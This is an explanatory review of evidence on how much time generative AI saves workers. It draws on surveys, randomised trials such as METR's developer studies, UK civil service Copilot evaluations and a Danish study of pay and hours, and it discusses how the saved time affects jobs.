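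The Northeastern survey also shows which groups are most likely to save time.

| Group | Workers who save at least an hour a week (%) |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59 |
| High school graduates | 20 |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19 |
| Men | 38 |
| Women | 27 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 25 |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 39 |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 28 |
| Information and technology | 74 |
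| Banking and finance | 54 |
| Professional services | 50 |
| Health care and social assistance | 26 |
| Hospitality and service | 20 |

Savings also rise steeply with seniority, which fits the high figures for managers in the RPS. Seniority may also help explain why workers under 25, who are rarely senior, are less likely to save time than those aged 25 to 44.

Most of the education gap comes from differences in who uses AI. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74 percent use it at least monthly, compared with 30 percent of high school graduates. About 80 percent of users with a graduate degree save an hour or more, compared with 67 percent of users with a high school education. If high school graduates were as likely to use AI as people with graduate degrees, and 67 percent of users still saved an hour or more, the gap would shrink from 39 points to about 10. The gap would probably shrink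 by less than that, because many high school graduates do work for which AI is less useful.

Training may also help. Among AI users whose employer gave them formal training, 83 percent save at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of other users. But employers may choose to train the people who have the most use for AI, so training may not cause the whole difference.

Because savings are so concentrated, few workers save close to the national average of 2.2 percent, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. The median worker saves nothing, since most workers don't use AI in a given week. Workplaces with the same average can also differ widely. Suppose two claims offices each have 40 handlers. In one, every handler saves an hour a week. In the other, five handlers save eight hours each and the rest save nothing. Both offices save 40 hours, or 2.5 percent of working time, but the second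 manager can give five people an extra day's work, while the first has to find a use for 40 separate hours. The second office may also have more to gain, if the other 35 handlers do similar work and could learn from the five.

An average of hours also treats everyone's time as equally valuable. When Lazer and colleagues value each saved hour by household income, the top 10 percent of workers account for 68 percent of the total. Household income is a crude measure of the value of an hour's work because it includes a partner's earnings, but the result suggests that the economic value of the savings is more concentrated than the hours.

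## How reported savings compare with measured performance

The savings described so far depend on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Researchers can test such guesses in a randomised trial, where they randomly choose which workers may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the average times with and without it. If they also ask participants how much time they think AI saved, they can compare those estimates with the measured difference.

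### The early trials

The best-known early studies appeared in 2023, and forecasters still use their numbers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that those with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour. Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments, and those with ChatGPT finished in about 40 percent less time. Peng and co-authors asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with an AI coding assistant finished in 56 percent less time.

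The writing and programming assignments suited AI unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the programming assignment, a simple web server, is unlike most programming and probably resembles code in the model's training data. Other researchers measured programmers' ordinary work by lines of code or completed changes, which rose by 14 to 51 percent. But those counts can rise without productivity improving if AI writes longer code or developers split one change into several.

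### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers for their trial who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and logged their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. Between February and June 2025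 they completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

The developers in METR's study expected AI to shorten the work by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Outside experts were even further off. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists whom METR offered to pay for accuracy predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

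The developers logged their own hours, so they knew roughly how long the work had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which the RPS also asks people to estimate. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20 percent must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, so she reports saving about 30 minutes when AI added 19.

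The developers misjudged the difference AI made to their completion times, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

The screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues didn't find clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

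Results from 16 developers don't establish that AI slows down office workers. Becker and colleagues say that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers' misjudgement is more worrying for surveys, because they were experienced and had just spent many hours on the tasks. A claims handler estimating her savings over a whole week has no better basis for comparison.

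### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out long programming jobs with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, as the intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new group.

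METR thinks these figures understate the effect because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept working without AI.

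Suppose AI saves developers 4 percent of their time on the tasks they submit and 50 percent on the ones they hold back. If the withheld tasks would take up a quarter of their total working time without AI, the true saving is about 15 percent. Nobody knows the actual share, and METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else while it runs, so it is unclear how many minutes to count for each. Even so, METR (2026) concluded in its progress report for February that recent models speed developers up materially.

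In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. This suggests that workers may be able to tell where AI helps most even if they are wrong about how much it helps.

### Copilot in the UK civil service

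The largest recent evaluations of AI in ordinary office work include several from the UK government, which tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel. None of them was randomised. (A large randomised trial of Copilot at private firms tracked changes in email, meetings and documents, but not workers' total output.)

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants received Copilot licences. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, based on 7,115 survey responses. That is 5.4 percent of an eight-hour day, about the same share as AI users report in the RPS. Respondents chose a time range, and the analysts used its midpoint, or 60 minutes for the top answer.

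People who liked Copilot may have been more likely to respond to the survey. About a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a given month, but only 2 percent of respondents said they never used it. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and the rest saved 26 minutes, the average per licence would be about 21 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and published its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For one week, 300 staff kept a diary of each use of Copilot, noting how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted the time spent as a loss if the person hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The table shows how these two corrections changed the average savings.

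| Task | Hours saved per use, as reported | Hours saved per use, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

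When each kind of task is weighted by how often people did it, the corrections reduce the average saving from a little over an hour per use to less than half an hour. The corrections are somewhat too strict, since a task that nobody would have done without Copilot may still be worth something. But counting an unwanted picture as an hour and a half saved would overstate the benefit.

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, but they collected little data on output because it wasn't a main aim. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. These findings are compatible with the 26 minutes a day that civil servants elsewhere reported saving. The department's staff reported saving nearly as much, with corrected diary entries adding up to about two hours a week per respondent, or 24 minutes a day. Thomas and Woolgar's (2025) public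 summary, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, lists the time savings but leaves out the finding on productivity.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports better and faster, taking under 13 minutes compared with almost 42 for the others. On data analysis in Excel they were less accurate and over four minutes slower, although people had reported large time savings on such work in their diaries. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, but they still show why time alone is a poor measure when quality also changes.

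The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has a better design, because it compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who didn't have it. It estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, after adjusting for job, grade, demographics and enthusiasm for AI. This is about a quarter less than the cross-government figure, although the departments and questions also differed. The comparison is still limited because staff volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, nobody measured their work before the trial, and all the answers are self-reported.

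### Checking and repairing AI output

Time savings shrink if someone has to correct what the AI produced. In METR's first trial, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The hours they logged should include this time, so it would have contributed to the measured slowdown.

Checking doesn't always take longer with AI. When the Department for Business and Trade asked its diarists to compare the time they spent on quality checks with and without Copilot, they reported that checking took less time for 51 percent of emails but more for about 30 percent of presentations and code reviews. Twenty-two percent of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information from Copilot, and 43 percent said they hadn't. Some of the 43 percent may have missed such errors, in which case they reported a saving but left the mistakes for someone else to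 find.

Surveys of AI users can miss work that falls on colleagues. If a claims handler saves 20 minutes by letting AI draft a report, and her supervisor needs 15 extra minutes to correct it, the office has saved only five minutes, but the handler will still report 20. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) counts a supervisor who doesn't use AI as having saved zero minutes, so it never subtracts the extra 15.

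There are signs of this in software development. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

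A team can still save time when review time rises by a larger percentage than writing time falls, because review starts from a smaller base. If a team spends 50 hours a week writing code and 5 hours reviewing it, a 20 percent cut in writing time saves 10 hours, while a 60 percent rise in review time adds only 3. The harm from bugs that reach customers is harder to estimate and may not appear for months.

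### Estimates from chat logs

AI companies can estimate time savings without asking workers. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) used the company's model, Claude, to review 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task had taken with AI and how long a skilled professional would need without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI saved 80 percent of the time. In one extreme case, it estimated that a user had finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes.

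To test how well Claude estimates task duration, the researchers gave it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks whose actual duration was known. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' own estimates, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.50. But Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones and tended to overestimate overall. The test covered only software tasks, and only the time people need to do them without AI.

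Economists often convert time savings into a log gain, the natural logarithm of the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If AI cuts the time by 80 percent, the task takes five times as long without it, and the log gain is about 1.6. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume a smaller current gain of 0.30 to 0.45, or 26 to 36 percent less time, based on field trials and leading firms. The table puts the main estimates on the same scale.

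| Estimate | Change in time for the same work (%) | Log gain | Minutes saved per hour with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's reading of chats, Anthropic | −80 | 1.61 | 240 |
| Simple web server, Peng and co-authors | −56 | 0.82 | 76 |
| Short writing tasks, Noy and Zhang | −40 | 0.51 | 40 |
| Range assumed by Korinek and colleagues | −26 to −36 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 21 to 34 |
| Workers' own estimates, RPS, Q2 2026 | −26 | 0.30 | 21 |
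| Returning developers, late 2025, METR | −18 | 0.20 | 13 |
| Customer support, Brynjolfsson and co-authors | −12 | 0.13 | 8 |
| New developers, late 2025, METR | −4 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Experienced developers, early 2025, Becker and colleagues | +19 | −0.17 | −10 |

The largest gains in trials come from short, self-contained tasks that researchers chose, and the smallest come from people doing their normal jobs. Chat logs have a similar selection problem, because people bring Claude the work they expect it to do well. Selection alone could account for the gap between 1.6 and the range from trials. If AI saves 80 percent of the time (a log gain of 1.6) on two-fifths of someone's work and nothing on the rest, the overall saving is 32 percent, a log gain of 0.39.

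Work outside the chat could also explain the difference. Anthropic can't see the time people spend checking an answer, correcting it or starting again in another conversation. A 90-minute task with an 80 percent saving takes 18 minutes in the chat. If the user spends 40 to 50 more minutes checking and correcting the result, the log gain drops to between 0.30 and 0.45. That is a lot of checking for most tasks, so selection probably explains at least part of the difference. Newer models may also explain some of it, since several of the trials tested older ones.

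Logs of professional work have the same weaknesses. METR (2026) used an AI model to judge 5,305 sessions in which seven of its own technical staff worked with Claude Code in January 2026. METR estimated that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, and treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Several of the staff estimated their own speed-up, and all their figures were lower than the model's. Some of the work was also nice-to-have. For one person, tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done made up about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI.

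The person with the highest ratio usually ran more than two agents at once. Trials that time tasks one at a time don't measure the gain from running agents in parallel, although the extra work may be less valuable.

Epoch AI avoids counting abandoned attempts as output by looking only at finished work. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each of 7,524 changes that OpenAI had accepted into the public code of its Codex agent. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. The result still depends on how accurately the models estimate the time people need.

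### Which way the errors run

The errors don't all run in the same direction.

| Source of error | Where it occurs | Likely effect on the estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Workers misjudge how long the work would take without AI | Surveys and diaries | Too high among METR's developers, unknown elsewhere |
| Enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer or respond | Copilot evaluations | Too high |
| People do extra tasks because AI makes them easy | Diaries and logs | Too high |
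| Colleagues check and repair the output | Surveys and logs | Too high |
| People bring AI only the tasks it does well | Logs | Too high as a measure of all work |
| Keen users refuse to work without AI or hold back tasks | METR's second trial | Too low |
| One person runs several agents at once | Trials that time single tasks | Too low |
| The top answer is open-ended | RPS and the cross-government Copilot survey | Too low |
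| AI improves quality but not speed | All estimates of time | Too low as a measure of productivity |

The net effect on the national estimate is unknown but could be large. US workers use AI in about 6.3 percent of their work hours. If AI saved as much time in each of those hours as METR measured among its returning developers, the national saving would be 1.4 percent of hours instead of the estimated 2.2 percent. With METR's 2025 result, it would be a loss of 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues' range gives a saving of 2.2 to 3.6 percent. Claude's estimates give 25 percent, which is hard to believe when so many firms struggle to find any effect.

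On this evidence, 2.2 percent is a reasonable middle estimate, but its closeness to the trial range doesn't confirm it, because software developers aren't typical office workers and the number of assisted hours is uncertain. A better test would give AI to a random half of a large group of office workers, measure what both halves produce, and then ask the users the RPS question. METR's experience suggests that such a trial gets harder to run every year, as fewer people agree to work without AI.

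## What workers and firms do with the time saved

If AI saves a claims handler an hour a week, she can settle more claims, write better letters, take on other tasks, rest, or work fewer paid hours. If she used to settle 20 claims in a 40-hour week and spends the saved hour on claims, she now settles about 20.5. If her employer instead cuts her paid week to 39 hours, she still settles 20. Her output per hour rises by about 2.5 percent either way, but the employer pays for less labour only in the second case. A rise in productivity therefore doesn't show whether employers want fewer hours.

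| Use of the saved hour | Measured output per hour | Paid hours the employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| More claims | Rises | Unchanged if there are enough extra claims to settle |
| Better letters | Usually unchanged, because a count of claims misses quality | Unchanged |
| Other tasks | Rises only if those tasks add to output | Unchanged |
| Rest at work | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the employer notices the slack |
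| Fewer paid hours | Rises | Falls |

If a worker goes home an hour early on the same salary, payroll records will probably still show 40 hours, so leaving early looks the same in the statistics as resting at her desk.

### Where workers say the time goes

Danish workers who save time by using chatbots mostly say they spend it on other work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked these workers what they did with the time. About 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks, and 29 percent spent more time on the task that AI had shortened. Only 7 percent took more breaks, and 6 percent had more leisure. People could give several answers, so the percentages don't show how they divided the time. Some may also have been reluctant to admit to resting.

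The jobs website Indeed got a similar answer from more than 80,000 people in eight countries in mid-2025. They most often used the time saved for other tasks and projects, HR Dive reports.

By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a study of South Korea, found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8 percent, but that people who saved more time had hardly increased their output more than others. It concludes that workers take the gain mainly as leisure on the job.

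The disagreement matters for jobs. If handlers rest during the time saved, their employer could ask them to do more or cut staff without losing any current output. If they already spend that time on other tasks, a smaller staff would have to drop some of those tasks.

### The Danish study of pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard's study is also the most thorough test so far of whether chatbots have changed pay or working hours. Working with Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed 11 occupations in which they expected effects to appear first: software developers, accountants, financial advisors, journalists, teachers, office clerks, and staff in IT support, customer support, marketing, HR and legal roles. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The main results come from the 2024 survey, which covered 7,000 workplaces. The researchers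 linked each person's answers to payroll records of monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

Chatbot users saved an average of 3.0 percent of their working hours, with a range of 0.7 percent for teachers to 6.1 percent for marketing professionals. Users here are the roughly 60 percent of respondents who had ever used a chatbot for work. If everyone else saved no time, the saving was about 1.8 percent of all hours in these occupations.

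Most employers accepted chatbots, and 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged their use. Where employers took no initiative, 41 percent of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had tried one and 28 percent used one daily.

Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more, but both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed. A simple pay comparison would therefore be misleading, so Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much the gap between two groups changes.

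The study compared workers' earnings with those of non-users in the same occupation whose employers didn't encourage chatbot use, adjusting for age, gender and experience. It then subtracted the earnings gap in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, from the gap in each later month.

For example, suppose a chatbot user earned 109 in November 2022 and a non-user earned 100. If both get a 10 percent raise by December 2024, they earn 119.9 and 110. The gap is still 9 percent, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. If chatbots had raised the user's pay by a further 3 percent, the gap would have grown to about 12 percent.

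The method assumes that both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. In records from before ChatGPT's release, users' pay was already growing slightly faster, so the researchers adjusted their pooled estimates for that trend.

They found no effect on earnings, hourly wages or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. They also found no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots daily or saved more than an hour on each day of use. No single occupation showed a clear effect, though the estimates for individual occupations are much less precise. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

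The researchers compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't in the same way. Total hours in the surveyed occupations changed by the same amount at both kinds of workplace, again to within 2 percent, and so did hiring and departure rates. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, as it had in exposed occupations in the United States, but the share of young workers didn't fall any faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

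### New tasks, new occupations and little extra pay

About 8 percent of users whose employers took no initiative had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 17 percent of those whose employers did take initiative. Roughly two-fifths of the new AI-related tasks involved producing material with AI, such as drafts and ideas. About a third involved checking AI output or making sure its use complied with rules, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into existing work. Users who saved more time were also more likely to have new tasks.

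Some of this work adds little to output. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. A teacher who saves an hour on lesson plans and then spends it looking for AI-written homework has about as much time as before. Fitting chatbots into existing work also takes time now, but it may save more later.

Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. By December 2024, their hours in their current occupation had risen by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users, roughly as if four more people in every hundred had moved into it since ChatGPT's release. The most common moves were into IT support and office work, where newcomers don't need a licence and can often choose their own tools. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed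 Danes.

If 4 percent of users gain 12 percent each, average earnings rise by only about 0.5 percent, which is too little for the study to detect. It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to AI. People who change occupation often do so for better pay, and the 12-point figure compares them with all other workers, most of whom stayed in the same occupation. The researchers acknowledge that chatbots may help people switch, or people who have just switched may find chatbots especially useful.

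Pay hardly changed for most users. An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), with data up to June 2024, estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached them as higher earnings. For someone who saves 3 percent of her hours, that is a raise of 0.1 to 0.2 percent, or $50 to $100 on a salary of $50,000.

Rigid pay scales can't fully explain the lack of measurable pay gains. Danish teachers' pay is set centrally, but software developers mostly negotiate their own, and neither group's pay rose measurably. Employers may not know that workers are using the tools, or may not want to reward use they didn't ask for. Workers may also accept the same pay because the job has become easier or more interesting. And if workers overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's study did, there is less gain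 to pass on as pay.

### What the null result can and can't show

If employers had cut users' paid hours by the full 3 percent that the average user saved, the Danish study would have detected the change, but it could have missed a cut of 1 percent.

It also can't show whether output rose, because the researchers' financial data on firms ended in 2022. They could measure pay and employment after ChatGPT's release, but not sales or productivity. Users whose hours didn't change may have produced 3 percent more, done better work, or taken longer breaks.

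A difference-in-differences comparison misses anything that affects users and non-users equally. If every insurer hires fewer people because it expects AI to do more soon, insurers that have adopted AI will look no different from those that haven't. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of such shared effects. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark held steady at 20 percent, and almost no non-users thought chatbots had affected their pay. The steady share could still hide a shortage of openings for young people, whose employment did fall.

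The study's biggest limitation is its age, since the last survey ran in November and December 2024 and the payroll records end that December. About 80 percent of users used ChatGPT, mostly to help with work they still did themselves, and agents weren't yet in wide use. According to The FRED Blog, the share of US workers who use generative AI for work in a given week rose by more than a third between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The study is good evidence that two years of chatbots left hours and pay almost unchanged in exposed jobs, but it doesn't measure any effects agents have had since.

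### Less email, but the same meetings

The Danish study relied on workers' own reports of the time they saved, while *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used software records of what people did. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers. The researchers then tracked both groups' activity in Outlook, Teams and Word for six months. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random assignment and software records make the comparison more reliable than a customer survey.

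Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, even though many people rarely used it and 10 percent never did. For regular users, who opened it in at least half the weeks, the researchers estimate a cut of 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They attribute the whole reduction to regular users, so this estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

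People with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, and regular users spent nearly an hour less on email outside working hours. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. The records don't show how much of that time went into productive work.

Results for documents were weaker. Regular Copilot users finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster when they were the main author, but the improvement was clear only for documents with several contributors. Copilot shortened the average completion time for those by about three days, from about 12. The number of documents people completed didn't change measurably.

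Meetings didn't get shorter, even though people used Copilot more in Teams than in the other applications. Dillon and colleagues think the main reason is coordination. People can change how they handle email on their own, but they can't shorten a meeting unless the others agree. If three people at a weekly one-hour meeting only listen, they could each read an AI summary in ten minutes instead and save two and a half hours a week between them, but somebody has to decide that they needn't come. In the trial, the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so there was little reason to change how the team worked.

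If meetings improve, people may also want more of them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and Cambon, suggests that teams might move brainstorming into meetings once software can take the notes. The added time could then cancel out the time saved. Dillon and colleagues found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which favours the coordination explanation.

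They also tested that explanation by comparing people who had more colleagues with Copilot to people who had fewer, and found no significant difference. But even in the first group, only 37 percent of close colleagues had it on average. A better test would give Copilot to whole departments and let them change their schedules.

### Do exposed workers work longer hours?

Some research suggests that AI lengthens the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did the previous day, to compare 2022 with 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, in occupations with different levels of exposure to generative AI. Being in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than a quarter of the way up, was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure.

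An increase of that size is hard to attribute to ChatGPT so early on. If the share of workers using AI was 40 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each extra user would have had to work over nine more hours a week to produce the difference. The study measures exposure rather than use, so its estimate could also reflect other changes in office work in 2023. The data are also noisy because each person keeps a diary for only one day.

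The researchers also studied the whole period from 2004 to 2023, measuring exposure to all kinds of AI by the similarity between AI patents and job descriptions. The same move up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about 1.15 when they compared each occupation with itself over time. They suggest this is because AI makes an extra hour of work more valuable and helps employers monitor staff. Hours rose more where workers had less bargaining power, which fits their argument that such workers get little of the gain as free time.

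The study leaves out the technology sector, and its diaries stop before most workers had used generative AI. The Danish study measured actual use a year later and found no change in recorded hours. Both findings could be right if people do extra work that payroll records miss, such as answering messages in the evening, but the Copilot trial found less email outside working hours.

One company's experience shows how AI can lead people to work more. In an interview with Counts, the Berkeley doctoral student Xingqi Maggie Ye describes observing a 200-person American technology company for eight months and conducting more than 40 interviews there. Employees took on work they would previously have left to others or not attempted. They sent prompts over lunch and in the evening and kept several AI jobs running at once, often without being asked. Many enjoyed the momentum at first, but some later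 felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, studied one company without a comparison group, so the study can't show how common this is or how much of it AI caused.

The better surveys from 2026 ask more about tasks than workloads. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* describes a March survey, conducted with the polling company Ipsos, of 2,021 people from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses. According to Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026), 20 percent of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job, and 15 percent said it had let them take on new types of work. These figures don't show whether the new work takes more or less time than the work AI took over.

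Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, asked about workloads in an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* reports that 46 percent of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using AI, while 5 percent said their workload had fallen. Hubstaff didn't weight the answers to match the workforce, and it has a commercial interest in the subject, so the poll is mainly a reason to run a more rigorous, independent survey.

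### Why scattered minutes rarely add up to a position

The FRED Blog reports an average US time saving of 2.2 percent of hours. At that rate, a branch office with ten claims handlers saves just under nine hours a week, less than a quarter of a full-time job. It can't reduce staffing by that amount unless someone wants shorter hours. An insurer with 1,000 handlers saves the equivalent of 22 full-time jobs. If 100 handlers leave each year, it could hire 78 replacements in the first year instead of 100, without dismissing anyone.

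Even the large insurer would find this difficult, because the savings come in small pieces at unpredictable times. The U.S. Census Bureau found that only 24 percent of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week. Ten minutes saved on a Tuesday morning don't help with a rush of claims on Friday. Handlers with different specialities can't always take over each other's work, and someone still has to answer the phone when business is slow. The manager may not know who has time to spare.

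Firms can more easily cut hours that they buy separately. If a firm pays a freelance translator by the page and AI now translates half the pages, it can immediately halve its spending on translation. Epoch AI found that about one in five American workers had given AI a task that they would previously have given to a colleague or contractor. These workers may not report any time saved, since they never did the task themselves, but a contractor who would have done it loses paid work.

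A firm has to reassign work to turn employees' spare minutes into fewer positions. Suppose an office has 40 claims handlers who each spend ten hours a week on letters, and AI cuts that to five. The office saves 200 hours a week, the equivalent of five full-time jobs, but at first each handler just has five spare hours. If the manager raises everyone's caseload by a seventh, 35 handlers can settle the claims that used to take 40. By then, though, the handlers may be using those five hours to call customers or train new staff, and the manager has to decide whether the office can do without that work.

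The office could also change the process, either by using standard letters for simple claims so that fewer people need to check them, or by having one small team handle all the letters. A separate team would concentrate the savings in a few jobs, but its members would have to read files that the original handler already knew. Such changes take planning and can fail. In the Copilot trial, workers used the tool in an average of 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another, and a worker's firm was a better predictor of use than the worker's previous work habits. Employers have a lot of influence over whether staff use AI, but even the Danish workplaces that combined encouragement, chatbots and training showed no measurable change in total hours by the end of 2024.

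## How augmentation differs from automation

Augmentation saves workers scattered minutes on tasks they still do themselves, and employers struggle to turn those minutes into fewer positions. With automation, AI does a task without the workers, so all the hours they spent on it are freed at once and the employer stops paying anyone to do it.

Korinek and colleagues' formal model treats a task, such as reviewing contracts, as many separate instances, so AI may help with some contract reviews, do others alone and play no part in the rest. In the model, a review becomes cheaper by the same percentage whether AI helps a worker do it (augmentation) or does it alone (automation), but the money goes to different places.

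Suppose an accounting firm produces 100 client reports a month, and each takes an accountant five hours at $60 an hour. With AI drafts, each report takes her three hours and 20 minutes. A rival firm buys a system that produces the reports without human help for $200 each. This example leaves out the price of the accountant's AI tool.

| | Without AI | Accountant drafts with AI | AI works unaided |
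|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per report | $300 | $200 | $200 |
| Accountants' hours per month | 500 | 333 | 0 |
| Monthly pay to accountants | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Monthly spending on software and computing | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |

Both firms save $10,000 a month. But the first still pays accountants for every report, while at the second, all the money that went to wages for the task now goes to capital.

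Automation takes the whole wage bill away from accountants even when the firm saves little. If the unaided system costs $290 per report, the firm saves only $10, but accountants lose $300 of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". An AI assistant that saved the same $10 would leave the other $290 with the accountants.

### Replacing a task and replacing a job

Automating a task eliminates a job only if the employer has little other reason to keep someone in it. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, an essay from a Washington think tank optimistic about automation, has examples of both outcomes. Self-service elevators eliminated tens of thousands of operators' jobs, because running the elevator was nearly all that operators did. Self-driving school buses may not eliminate any jobs, since few parents will put an eight-year-old on a bus with no adult.

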